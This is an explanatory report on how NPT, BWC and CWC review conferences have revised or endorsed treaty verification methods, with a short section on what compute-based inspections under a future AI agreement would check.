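# Review Conferences as a Venue for Revising Arms Control Verification, and Their Fit for AI Agreements

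## What is a review conference, and what can it change?

A review conference is a meeting of all the parties to a treaty, usually every five years, at which they assess how the treaty is working and agree on next steps. Three arms control treaties have long held such meetings: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them; the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975; and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. The parties' review includes verification, meaning the methods for checking that members comply. Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI would have to decide whether to copy this arrangement for a technology whose chips and training practices change within months. The changes a review conference can make differ from treaty to treaty.

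### Who attends, and how the parties decide

The NPT has 191 parties, and its eleventh review conference met in New York for four weeks in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). CWC conferences are much shorter. The fifth had five working days in The Hague in May 2023, and opening statements took up about seven and a half hours of that time, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports for CBW Events, *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023). BWC conferences have usually lasted two or three weeks.

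A review conference comes at the end of a review cycle, which covers the period since the last conference and includes preparatory and intersessional meetings. Before the 2023 CWC conference, a working group of member states met for about a year, the treaty's secretariat wrote a long account of how the convention had operated since 2018, and a board of independent scientists reported on changes in chemistry. NPT parties hold three preparatory sessions, then divide the work of the conference among three main committees, the second of which handles nuclear inspections.

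Only the parties to a treaty make decisions at its review conference, but others can attend. The draft rules for the 2026 NPT conference, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), entitle the heads of the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency to attend and submit material. States outside the treaty and other international organisations can apply for observer status, and non-governmental organisations that attend can ask for the documents. The 2023 CWC conference heard from Israel, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, a chemical trade association and campaign groups, though only after an argument over which groups to admit.

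The parties aim to adopt a final document, which can be "substantive", with assessments and commitments, or "procedural", recording only that the meeting took place. They adopt it by consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because nobody votes, and a delegation that dislikes a passage can let it through by staying silent. However, any one party can prevent adoption by objecting.

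The written rules allow votes on matters of substance, but by custom review conferences decide them by consensus. If NPT parties cannot agree on such a matter, the draft rules for 2026 require the president to defer a vote for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. After that, two-thirds of those present and voting can carry the decision, provided they include a majority of the participating states. The CWC rule is similar, with a delay of 24 hours. CWC parties have voted on substance at their annual meetings, but not at review conferences. CBW Events reported that, before the 2023 conference, some governments were interested in putting the final document to a vote, while others saw political drawbacks. Parties do vote in elections, and a secret ballot for two vice-chairs at that conference gave Lithuania 91 votes, North Macedonia 86 and Russia 45. On substance, a single party can still block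 agreement in practice, and the last three NPT conferences ended without an agreed outcome.

### The three review clauses

The NPT's review clause is the oldest and least detailed. Article VIII(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), required one conference in Geneva, five years after the treaty entered into force, to review its operation "with a view to assuring that the purposes of the Preamble and the provisions" were being realised. A majority of the parties may obtain further conferences at five-year intervals by requesting them. The clause does not mention science or technology.

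Article XII of the BWC, quoted in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, likewise provided for a review conference five years after entry into force, or earlier if a majority of parties requested it, and required the review to consider new science and technology relevant to the convention. But it provided for only one conference, and the parties have kept the series going by deciding each time when to meet next. In 1980 they decided to hold the second conference between 1985 and 1990, and in 1991 they recommended a conference at least every five years, according to the *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018). They have renewed the requirement to consider new science in the same way. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) opens with the 2006 decision that set the conference's deadline and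 required it to consider new science.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, drafted two decades later, calls in Article VIII, paragraph 22, for reviews within a year of the fifth and tenth anniversaries of its entry into force, and then every five years "unless otherwise decided upon". The reviews must take relevant scientific and technological developments into account.

Only the CWC sets a regular interval for review conferences that applies without anyone requesting one, and even there the parties can change it. In practice, conferences have followed much the same schedule under all three treaties, with some delays. NPT parties, for example, met in 2015, 2022 and 2026, and will next meet in 2031.

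The three clauses provide for a review, but none lets the parties change anything. Article X(2) did once give NPT parties a larger power, to decide by majority how long the treaty should last, and in 1995 they used it to extend the treaty indefinitely. Whether a review conference can change a verification method depends on the rest of each treaty and on who runs the inspections.

### How each treaty checks compliance

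The NPT leaves inspection to a separate organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has its own statute and members. Under Article III, each party without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are checks that nobody diverts this material to weapons. The state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with what they find, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and access, and 144 states have one, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors calls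 on it to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board has found six states in non-compliance, according to NTI, a Washington research and advocacy group. NTI also notes that the NPT has no verification for its disarmament commitments.

The CWC has its own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All members sit in its Conference, which meets every year. An Executive Council of 41 members supervises the work between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. Verification relies on declarations that inspectors check on site. The strictest rules cover Schedule 1, a list of chemicals that have been used as weapons or easily could be. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state that wants to open a facility for such chemicals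 must declare it at least 180 days before work begins and conclude an agreement on how inspectors will operate there. Each year it reports the past year's activities and, separately, its plans for the next.

The BWC bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspection system to check whether they comply. Instead, the parties have confidence-building measures, which are yearly exchanges of information on matters such as laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. A small Implementation Support Unit, created by the 2006 conference, gives them administrative help.

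### Four levels at which a method can change

A verification method may be based on the treaty itself, a technical annex, a decision by a body of member states, or a secretariat's working procedures. The further down this list its basis is, the fewer people have to agree to change the method.

Parties have never amended the text of the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). An NPT amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA Board. A majority with the same makeup must then ratify it, and even then it binds only the states that ratify. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a special Amendment Conference can consider an amendment, and a single negative vote defeats it. The closest parties have come to changing any of the three treaties was an attempt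 to add a legally binding protocol to the BWC, which was to include measures for checking compliance. A group of BWC parties worked on the protocol from 1995 to 2001, negotiating over a draft from 1997. Their chair proposed a compromise version in April 2001, but they failed to agree on it that summer.

**Technical annexes.** The CWC has a faster route for changing administrative and technical matters in its annexes. A state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council favours the change and no state objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the Conference decides at its next session. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. Some provisions cannot be changed this way, including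 the part of the Verification Annex on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at another's site.

Member states first used this route to change the list of chemicals after an attempt in 2018 to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in England, with a nerve agent of the Novichok family. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding such agents to Schedule 1. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected at first but agreed once the others accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals. The Director-General finished evaluating the three countries' proposal on 14 December 2018. Member states approved the changes at their annual session on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly eighteen months after the evaluation.

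**Decisions by member states' bodies.** Many of the rules that govern inspectors' work are in neither the treaty nor an annex. The OPCW adopted two sets of such rules outside its review conferences. In October 2011 its Executive Council adopted guidelines for working out the number of inspections under Article VI, which covers chemical industry and other permitted uses. In November 2012 the yearly Conference adopted guidelines on the number, intensity, duration, timing and mode of inspections at Schedule 1 facilities.

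**Working procedures.** In July 2013 the OPCW's Technical Secretariat issued its own procedure for cases where inspectors find Schedule 1 activities that a state has not declared. If the activities should have appeared in the yearly report on the past year, the inspectors record an issue requiring further attention, and the file stays open until the state declares them. The Secretariat can settle significant questions even at this lowest level, as it did after the Novichok change. The convention has no explicit rules on what a state must declare after the list of chemicals grows, so the Secretariat worked out an answer from the existing provisions. It also announced in a staff note that facilities already working with the new substances could continue if any amended declaration arrived by 2 October 2020, although a strict reading might have required a pause of 180 days.

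The table gives the reach of a review conference at each level.

| Level | NPT | CWC | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | No: a separate amendment conference | No: a separate Amendment Conference | No: states must accept an amendment individually |
| Technical annexes | None exist | In principle, after the Executive Council has examined the proposal | None exist |
| Decisions by member states | No: the IAEA Board decides on safeguards | Yes | Yes |
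| Working procedures | No: they belong to the IAEA | Indirectly, through guidelines to the Secretariat | No inspectorate exists |

The CWC column looks strong because the treaty's drafters made each review conference a special session of the OPCW's Conference, which oversees both the Council and the Secretariat. The parties can therefore review a practice and issue instructions about it in the same week. But the Conference also meets every year, so the parties can do almost everything they could do at a review without waiting for one. This makes it hard to show that any given change needed the five-yearly meeting.

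For the NPT, by contrast, the bodies that control safeguards belong to a separate organisation, the IAEA, some of whose members, such as India and Pakistan, have never joined the treaty. A review conference can urge the IAEA to act, or urge states to accept what the IAEA offers, but it has no authority over either. The chair of the 2024 preparatory session credited the IAEA with adapting safeguards techniques to new technology, in reflections reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

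With no other organisation to turn to, BWC parties have the most use for their review conferences, and the least verification to revise.

### Making, endorsing, ordering and interpreting

Even when the parties can act, a review conference's final document often changes a verification method less than the wording suggests. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) includes a clear example of each thing a conference can do.

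In 1986 the parties changed what governments were to report by creating the confidence-building measures. These were exchanges of data on research centres and laboratories and on abnormal outbreaks, along with encouragement to publish research and promote contacts between scientists. The parties left the details to an expert meeting, which settled them in Geneva in the spring of 1987. At the 1991 conference they changed the reporting again by amending the measures and adding three more, including declarations of past offensive and defensive programmes.

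The 1991 conference also *ordered* work by setting up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts listed 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to sampling and interviews, and concluded in 1993 that some of them would strengthen the convention. This led to a special conference in 1994 that ordered the protocol negotiations, but not directly to any inspections. The 2022 conference ordered work again, this time from a Working Group. The mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven topics, including "compliance and verification". According to CBW Events (2026), the group had used 50 working days and had ten left. It is to report to the next review conference, due in 2027. So far, the BWC's orders for work have mostly led to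 further orders, which are not in themselves progress on verification.

To *endorse* is to approve what somebody else has done. In 2006, BWC parties endorsed the results of the yearly meetings they had held from 2003 to 2005. NPT parties can likewise endorse the Additional Protocol, but a state's duty to admit inspectors under it comes from the state's own agreement with the IAEA. Endorsement may still carry political weight, but that weight is difficult to measure because the endorsed method would exist anyway.

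Finally, the parties can *interpret* the treaty by agreeing on what its existing words cover. BWC parties declared in 1986 that the convention covers all relevant current and future scientific developments, and in 1996 that it effectively prohibits the use of biological weapons, although Article I does not list use among the banned activities. Such statements can have legal effect. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, concluded that an agreement among all the parties on a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it, even if the agreement is not itself binding. There is no such agreement while the parties hold conflicting positions, so consensus has a value here that a vote lacks. Two-thirds of the parties could adopt a text over open objections to its reading of the treaty, but those objections would be evidence that the parties had no common reading. Interpretation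 can therefore keep a prohibition up to date with science, but it does not provide a way to check whether parties are complying.

### What inspectors would check under an AI agreement

No international agreement yet sends inspectors to AI developers. Proposals for one tend to start from computing power, because hardware is easier to find and count than software. Inspectors would check how many chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, a company or country holds, of what type, and whether the installed chips match those declared. They would check data centres, the buildings where thousands of chips work together, whose size shows in satellite images and electricity use. They would also need evidence about training runs, the long computations that produce a model, ideally from records of which chips ran and for how long, without access to the developer's code or data.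 From that evidence they could work out whether a run had crossed a compute threshold, a quantity of computation above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for instance, set one such threshold at 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. Five thousand chips twice as fast would take the same time, so a rule requiring sites with ten thousand chips to declare themselves would miss the run, even though the compute threshold had not changed. Drafters would have to decide whether to set each of these numbers in the treaty text, in an annex, by a decision of member states, or in an inspectorate's own procedures.

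## Have NPT review conferences changed nuclear safeguards?

At the time of the first NPT review conference in 1975, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that a state's declared nuclear material was where its accounts listed it. By 2010 they were also looking for material and plants that a state might have hidden. The treaty's parties held eight review conferences over those 35 years, and five produced agreed language on safeguards. But the IAEA and its Board of Governors made the actual changes. Comparing the dates of the conferences' statements with those of the IAEA's decisions helps show whether the conferences contributed anything.

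### What the IAEA changed, and when

NPT inspections were first based on a standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published in 1972. Stoiber (2003), in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*, describes its measures as basically a way to control and account for material at specific facilities. A state could therefore show inspectors its declared reactors and build other plants in secret, as Iraq did. Stoiber, who directed nuclear policy offices in the US government, dates Iraq's weapons programme from at least the early 1970s. International inspectors documented it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

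On 18 July 1991 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution on Iraq's violation of its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's record of a later Board discussion, Australia's representative called the violation the first and only such case in the history of the NPT. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's existing right to carry out special inspections. These are extra visits, to undeclared places if necessary, that the IAEA can make when it considers a state's information inadequate. In 1993 the IAEA's staff began Programme 93+2 to work out how to detect undeclared activities. The programme was named after its starting year and the two years it was meant to take.

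In June 1995, the Board endorsed some measures that the IAEA could apply under existing agreements. Others needed fresh consent from each state, so the Board approved the model Additional Protocol for them in May 1997. Inspectors can also use the wider access under a protocol to take environmental samples that may reveal traces of nuclear work.

The IAEA then had to combine the old and new measures. Under its State-level approach, it considers everything it knows about a country's nuclear activities and plans inspections for the country as a whole, instead of one facility at a time. If it has credible assurance that the country has no hidden enrichment or reprocessing plants, it can reduce routine checks on less sensitive material.

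| Date | What the IAEA did | What NPT parties wrote, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Published the standard NPT safeguards agreement | 1975: called for better techniques and instruments |
| February 1991 | Director General proposed more special inspections | September 1990: urged their use, in a text never adopted |
| July 1991 | Board adopted a resolution on Iraq's breach | 2000: called on Iraq to cooperate fully |
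| February 1992 | Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections | No specific text |
| March 1995 | Board endorsed the general direction of Programme 93+2 | May 1995: called for support for Board decisions |
| June 1995 | Board endorsed measures under existing agreements | 2000: noted them |
| May 1997 | Board approved the model Additional Protocol | 2000: fully endorsed its measures |
| September 2005 | Board tightened the terms for states with little nuclear material | 2010: encouraged those states to accept the change |
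| September 2014 | Board took note of a detailed account of the State-level approach | 2010: had already welcomed the approach |

### General support, 1975 to 1985

The early conferences left safeguards methods to the IAEA. The *Final Declaration of the First Review Conference of the NPT 1975* (1975) recommends "more attention and fuller support" for safeguards techniques, instruments and data-handling. The parties also welcomed the standing advisory group on safeguards that the IAEA's Director General had already set up.

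The 1980 review conference adopted no declaration, though safeguards were not the reason. *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the parties were generally satisfied with the IAEA's procedures but stressed that these would have to keep improving as the amount of nuclear material grew and plants became more complex.

The *Final Declaration of the Third Review Conference of the NPT 1985* (1985) is longer and more technical. The parties welcomed a completed project to design safeguards for centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, and asked for new instruments to be introduced quickly and for better ways to evaluate how effective safeguards were. They also noted with satisfaction that the IAEA had detected no diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material. This could be true despite Iraq's hidden programme, because it covered only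 material under safeguards. But the parties also declared that the commitments in Articles I to III, including the commitment not to seek nuclear weapons, "have been met". By Stoiber's dating, Iraq had then been breaking that commitment for a decade. A review conference has no inspectors of its own, so in 1985 the parties could only repeat what the IAEA and other governments had told them.

Some recommendations from these years led to action. In 1975 the parties urged the IAEA to develop its advice on physical protection (guarding nuclear material against theft) and to help states pay for technical assistance. A convention on physical protection followed, and in 1990 delegates described it as the result of the 1975 recommendation. In their 1985 declaration, the parties also credited the 1975 conference with a new IAEA channel for funding assistance projects. Neither is a method for checking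 that a state has not diverted material to weapons. The parties came closer to one in 1985, when they recommended an international system for storing plutonium under the IAEA, but in 1990 delegates drafted a sentence regretting the lack of progress.

### The 1990 text on special inspections

The 1990 conference broke down over disarmament, mainly a ban on nuclear tests, and adopted no final declaration. But its safeguards text was the most inventive the parties had yet drafted. Five days after the conference closed, the IAEA circulated the text to its members at the request of 23 delegations (IAEA, *Fourth NPT Review Conference*, 1990).

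In the draft, the delegates would have urged the IAEA "not to hesitate to take full advantage of its rights", including special inspections. The 1972 standard agreement allowed special inspections, but the IAEA still had no experience of using them. Delegates therefore asked it to study the possible scope and procedures of these inspections, and what information they would require. They also invited it to consider randomised inspections, in which a state cannot predict where inspectors will go. They suggested trying these first in the nuclear-weapon states, combined with full reporting, and using the results to improve safeguards everywhere.

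There is some evidence that the 1990 review conference had an effect. Britain made its own proposals on special inspections there on 22 August 1990, and in October 1991 a member of parliament asked what the IAEA had done about them. In a written answer (Hansard, 1991), a minister pointed to a statement to the Board on 26 February 1991 in which Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, proposed several improvements, including more use of special inspections. Blix made the proposal before inspectors entered Iraq after the war, so it cannot have been a response to what they found there.

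The order of events is only suggestive. The minister was answering a question about British diplomacy, and named something that came after the British proposals without showing that they caused it. Iraq had also invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and many governments were already worried about its weapons. The Board waited another year to reaffirm the power, by which time it had the evidence from Iraq. So delegates to a review conference seem to have seen the need before the crisis, but the Board agreed to act only after it. The delegates were also asking the IAEA to use a right it already had, which is easier than creating a new one.

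### What paragraph 11 of the 1995 decision does

In 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a set of decisions without a vote, though they again failed to agree on a final declaration. Decision 2 lists principles and objectives for the treaty (NPT Review and Extension Conference, 1995). Its paragraph 11 is the closest the parties have come to a standing instruction on updating safeguards.

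The paragraph opens by stating that safeguards "should be regularly assessed and evaluated", but it sets no interval and doesn't say who should do the assessment. That could be the IAEA's staff, its Board or the next review conference. In practice the parties left it to the IAEA, which paragraph 9 calls the "competent authority" on compliance with safeguards agreements. A drafter who wanted to guarantee a regular technical review would have to specify who does it, how often, and what must happen if the method proves inadequate.

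The next part is more useful to the IAEA. In it, the parties said that Board decisions to strengthen safeguards "should be supported and implemented" and that the IAEA's capability to detect undeclared activities "should be increased". They did not restrict this support to decisions the Board had already taken, so it also covered the measures the Board endorsed a month later and the model protocol of 1997. However, "should" does not oblige a state to accept anything. In paragraph 10, by contrast, the parties reminded states without a safeguards agreement that Article III already requires one.

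The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Summary Record of the 9th Meeting* (1995) shows why it was easier for delegates to agree to support the Board than to support a particular programme. It covers three and a half hours of drafting in the committee on safeguards on 4 May, a week before the parties adopted Decision 2. The delegates spent much of that time on one sentence about Programme 93+2. They disagreed about what the Board had done in March. Australia believed the Board had taken a decision, while others thought there were only conclusions by its chairman.

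Australia's delegate said the conference's role was to guide the IAEA, and proposed that the conference itself endorse the programme's general direction and call on all states to support it. Eleven delegations backed the proposal. Algeria objected that the Board was still discussing the technical, financial and legal aspects, and that the conference must not prejudge its decisions. Australia accepted this concern as legitimate, since the programme was still in research and development, and offered to add "without prejudging its outcome". France found that wording too negative. Delegates then tried replacing "programme" with "process", "project" and "this work", and finally settled on China's suggestion to simply call on all states for "their continued support".

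The sentence went to a drafting committee, but the conference produced no final declaration, so it never became agreed text. Decision 2 does not mention Programme 93+2. Paragraph 11 refers to decisions the Board has adopted, so the Board decides first and the parties support the result. This avoids Algeria's objection but also leaves out Australia's idea that the parties should guide the Board.

The parties have kept the formula since. In 2000 they added efficiency to effectiveness as an aim of the Board's decisions. In 2010 they recommended supporting decisions by the IAEA's "policy bodies", a term broad enough to include both the Board and the annual General Conference, where every member has a seat.

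### From endorsement in 2000 to disagreement in 2010

The parties gave the Board's work its strongest support in 2000. In that year's final document, reprinted in MCIS and CNS's *NPT Briefing Book 2010* (2010), they noted the measures of June 1995 and fully endorsed those in the model Additional Protocol. They also adopted the IAEA's aim of checking that a state's declaration is both correct (what it declares is accurate) and complete (it leaves nothing out).

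The 2010 document, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, has two parts with different standing. The first reviews how the treaty had operated. A note describes this review as "the responsibility of the President" and says it reflects what happened to the best of the President's knowledge. The conference only took note of the review, but the parties adopted the second part, a list of recommended actions. Quoting a paragraph from the review as the agreed view of all NPT parties therefore overstates its status, although the wording shows what the President thought the parties could tolerate.

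The difference between the two documents is easiest to see on the Additional Protocol.

| Question | 2000 final document | 2010 review, noted only | 2010 actions, adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parties support the protocol's measures? | They "fully endorse" them | They note that the measures increase confidence | They encourage states to conclude protocols |
| Are the measures part of the safeguards system? | The IAEA is introducing them as "an integral part" | That is the view of "numerous States" | Not addressed |
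| Must a state accept them? | All parties "must" implement strengthening measures | It is each state's "sovereign decision" | States should act "as soon as possible" |

The change from "an integral part" to a view held by numerous states matters to a legal argument. Article III of the treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards in accordance with "the Agency's safeguards system". If the Additional Protocol's measures are part of that system, one could argue that the treaty already obliges these states to accept them. Stoiber set out this possibility before the 2005 conference and argued that a consensus statement that the treaty's phrase includes the protocol would have legal effect as an agreed interpretation. Seeking such a statement was risky, though, because failure could serve as evidence that the reading lacked support.

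Before the 2005 conference, some governments proposed making the Additional Protocol the mandatory standard under Article III, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The conference adopted nothing of substance. By 2010 the disagreement was explicit, and the review records both sides.

Paragraph 13 repeats the aim of checking correctness and completeness, and attaches it to the basic safeguards agreements that all parties without nuclear weapons must have. Paragraph 17 states that these agreements have provided only "a limited level of assurance" about undeclared activities. It adds that the protocol's measures increase that assurance, but that concluding a protocol is a sovereign decision, binding once the protocol is in force. The parties therefore largely agreed on what inspectors should be able to find, but disagreed on whether every state had to give them the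 access they needed to find it.

Paragraph 18 is a compromise on the same point. In it, "many States" recognise the basic agreements and the protocols as integral elements of the system. Where a state has both, the two together are the "enhanced verification standard for that State". The words "for that State" keep the higher standard from applying to a state that has declined the protocol. The paragraph also calls the protocol a significant confidence-building measure, which suits those who see it as optional. Paragraph 19 stresses the confidentiality of safeguards information, a natural concern for any state asked to hand over more of it.

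Paragraph 20, on the State-level approach, contains no such division. The President recorded that the conference welcomed the IAEA's work on the approach, described the result as more comprehensive, flexible and effective, and noted that the IAEA had introduced integrated safeguards, which combine old and new measures, in 47 states.

The parties did encourage states, in Action 28, to conclude Additional Protocols and to apply them provisionally before they enter into force. In Action 29, they asked the IAEA to help states do so, but they called for measures to promote universal acceptance only of the basic agreements, not of the protocol. Small quantities protocols exempt states with little or no nuclear material from most inspection procedures. The Board had narrowed that exemption in September 2005, and in Action 31 the parties encouraged states on the older terms to amend or rescind their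 protocols. In Action 34, they encouraged states to develop a "robust, flexible, adaptive and cost effective" technology base for safeguards. The parties did not choose a technique, set an inspection frequency or give the IAEA a deadline in any of these actions.

### Ratification or political cover?

The dates mostly support the reading that the conferences merely endorsed what the IAEA had already done. The advisory group, the centrifuge project, the model Additional Protocol and the narrower exemption for small quantities all existed before the parties mentioned them. The parties took three years to endorse the model protocol and nearly five to support the change on small quantities, and the IAEA applied both in the meantime. The main exception is special inspections, an idea that a conference raised but failed to adopt.

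Ratification may still have helped, because the Board may have needed public backing from a wider group of states to make a more intrusive system easier to defend. Most NPT parties have no seat on the Board at any given time, and many of them would have to open more of their territory to inspectors.

Participants in 1995 spent an evening on one sentence, so they plainly thought that endorsement mattered. The American delegate gave the most practical reason for it, which was that the IAEA would need "practical assistance and cooperation" from states if it was to move quickly. Austria's delegate wanted the text to recognise the countries that were already helping. Both were thinking of governments' help with the programme, which the Board could not simply order. Similarly, the 23 delegations that wanted to send the failed 1990 text to the IAEA evidently believed that language on safeguards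 could be useful even without formal adoption.

None of this shows that the Board would have held back without the conferences. It had endorsed the direction of Programme 93+2 before the 1995 conference opened, and it narrowed the small quantities exemption four months after the 2005 conference had failed. Many of the same governments also sat in both bodies. When China hesitated over the sentence in 1995, the Greek delegate pointed out that China had played a key part in the Board's own discussions of the programme. Better evidence would be a Board member who had resisted the new measures and then cited Decision 2 as a reason for accepting them. The delegates in the 1995 record were instead explaining what they wanted from the conference.

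The State-level approach is a harder test of the idea of cover, because the 2010 welcome came before the main dispute. From 2012, Russia and several other IAEA members questioned how the approach would work and whether it would treat states equally. The IAEA's staff had to explain it to the Board in reports in 2013 and 2014. Any protection the welcome gave the IAEA was not enough to prevent this dispute. One reason may be that the welcome carried little weight, because it was part of a review that the parties only noted.

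Endorsement probably had more influence on states deciding whether to accept an Additional Protocol. A protocol was in force in 102 states at the time of the 2010 conference and is in force in 144 now. Repeated calls by NPT parties may have helped, but so may pressure from individual governments and suppliers of nuclear technology. Nobody can tell from the totals alone how much each of these contributed.

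A related case suggests that arguments at review conferences can build support for a decision in another body. For years the United States and others wanted suppliers to sell nuclear equipment only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Stoiber describes how governments that failed to get such a rule in one forum took it to another, which is known as forum shopping. In 1975 NPT parties recorded it as the view of "many". In 1990 they came within one word of endorsing it, but five countries, including the Soviet Union and Britain, would not accept that suppliers should "require" such safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, adopted the condition in 1992, and the NPT parties endorsed it in 1995. This was a rule about trade and took about twenty years, so it is not much of a model for revising inspection techniques.

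Both sides can also use the review documents as political cover. A government that refuses an Additional Protocol can cite the "sovereign decision" in the 2010 review, while the IAEA's supporters can cite the full endorsement in 2000. Even the status of the 2000 document is disputed. According to Stoiber, at a preparatory meeting in 2003 Cuba described certain language in it as binding on all parties, while the United States did not consider itself bound by every statement. The parties had weakened their own description of the Board's model protocol, but the protocol itself stayed the same.

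### The 2026 drafts

The first draft of the 2026 final document, known as the zero draft, drew on earlier reviews. It called IAEA safeguards "a fundamental component" of the non-proliferation regime, as the 2010 review had done, and essential for peaceful nuclear commerce, as the parties had said in 1985. Diplomats have good reasons to reuse such phrases, since governments have accepted them before. But Stoiber warned that parties who insist on past formulations can fail to reflect changed circumstances.

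The conference ended without agreement, so none of the draft language took effect. NPT parties last adopted a recommendation on the Additional Protocol in 2010. That recommendation, Action 28, encourages states to accept the protocol's inspection measures, which the IAEA Board approved in 1997.

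## Have CWC review conferences changed chemical inspections?

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can use a review conference to instruct their inspectors, whereas NPT parties can only encourage the IAEA. The convention's drafters required the first review conference, held in 2003, to recommend improvements to inspections of the chemical industry.

### The order to the first review conference

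The order appears in Part IX of the convention's Verification Annex, which covers "other chemical production facilities". These plants make organic chemicals that are not on any of the convention's three schedules, which rank chemicals by risk, with Schedule 1 the highest. Most make ordinary products, but some have multipurpose equipment and flexible piping that a government could quickly set up to make weapons.

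A state must declare any plant site that made more than 200 tonnes of these unlisted chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt. Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice and stay no longer than 24 hours unless the state agrees to an extension. They check that the site's activities match its declaration and, above all, that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals.

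The drafters delayed these inspections until the fourth year after the convention entered into force, and arranged for a review once inspectors had some experience. Paragraph 26 of Part IX, as reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, required the first review conference to re-examine Part IX as part of a comprehensive review of industry verification, and then to "make recommendations so as to improve the effectiveness" of the system. It did not require the conference to make those improvements, and it did not apply to later conferences.

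Delegates from 113 states met the requirement, at least formally. According to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session of the Conference* (2003), inspectors had completed 97 inspections of these plants by the end of 2002. The delegates judged the inspections useful, but found that the method for choosing plants did not use all the treaty's factors and "must be further improved". They agreed that the OPCW needed to apply the treaty's selection rule in full, decide soon how states could propose sites, carry out more inspections and review how inspectors conducted them.

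Delegates then asked the Executive Council to continue working on these issues with the Secretariat and to bring recommendations to the Conference "at an early date", although the drafters had left the problem to the review conference. Delegates did not change the text of Part IX, and they confirmed that the convention's overall balance between types of plant was valid.

### What became of the requests

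The 2003 and 2008 conferences made many other requests about verification. The table follows seven of the more specific ones.

| Request | Made in | What followed | Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for inspecting Schedule 1 facilities | 2003 | Guidelines adopted in November 2012 | Yearly Conference | 9½ years |
| Explore electronic declarations | 2003 | System due to cover all industry declarations by mid-2009 | Secretariat | About 6 years |
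| Study how to meet the treaty's requirement for sampling | 2003 | Sampling began at Schedule 2 sites in 2007 | Secretariat | About 4 years |
| Consider making states report when a plant stops declared work | 2003 | Council had not discussed it by 2008 | Nobody | None |
| Agree how states can propose sites for inspection | 2003 | Still no agreement in 2011 | Nobody | None |
| Continue talks on how often to inspect plants | 2008 | Guidelines on inspection numbers adopted in October 2011 | Executive Council | 3½ years |
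| Settle when states must declare dilute Schedule 2 chemicals | 2008 | Limits adopted in December 2009 | Yearly Conference | 20 months |

Changes followed most of these requests, but the requests may not have caused them. The Secretariat and some governments were already developing software for electronic declarations when delegates asked the Director-General to explore the idea in 2003. By early 2008, eight states had submitted their industry declarations electronically.

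CBW Events (2008) reported that the Secretariat then planned to accept electronic declarations for other chemical production facilities in late 2008 and for scheduled chemicals in the first half of 2009. States were to send the files on CD-ROM.

Sampling is a better test because it affects what inspectors can find. At a Schedule 2 site, it lets them check for chemicals the operator has not declared. The Verification Annex had always allowed sampling at these sites, but the Secretariat began doing it only in 2007, ten years after the convention entered into force. By the end of that year, inspectors had taken samples at 11 sites in 11 countries, according to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2008).

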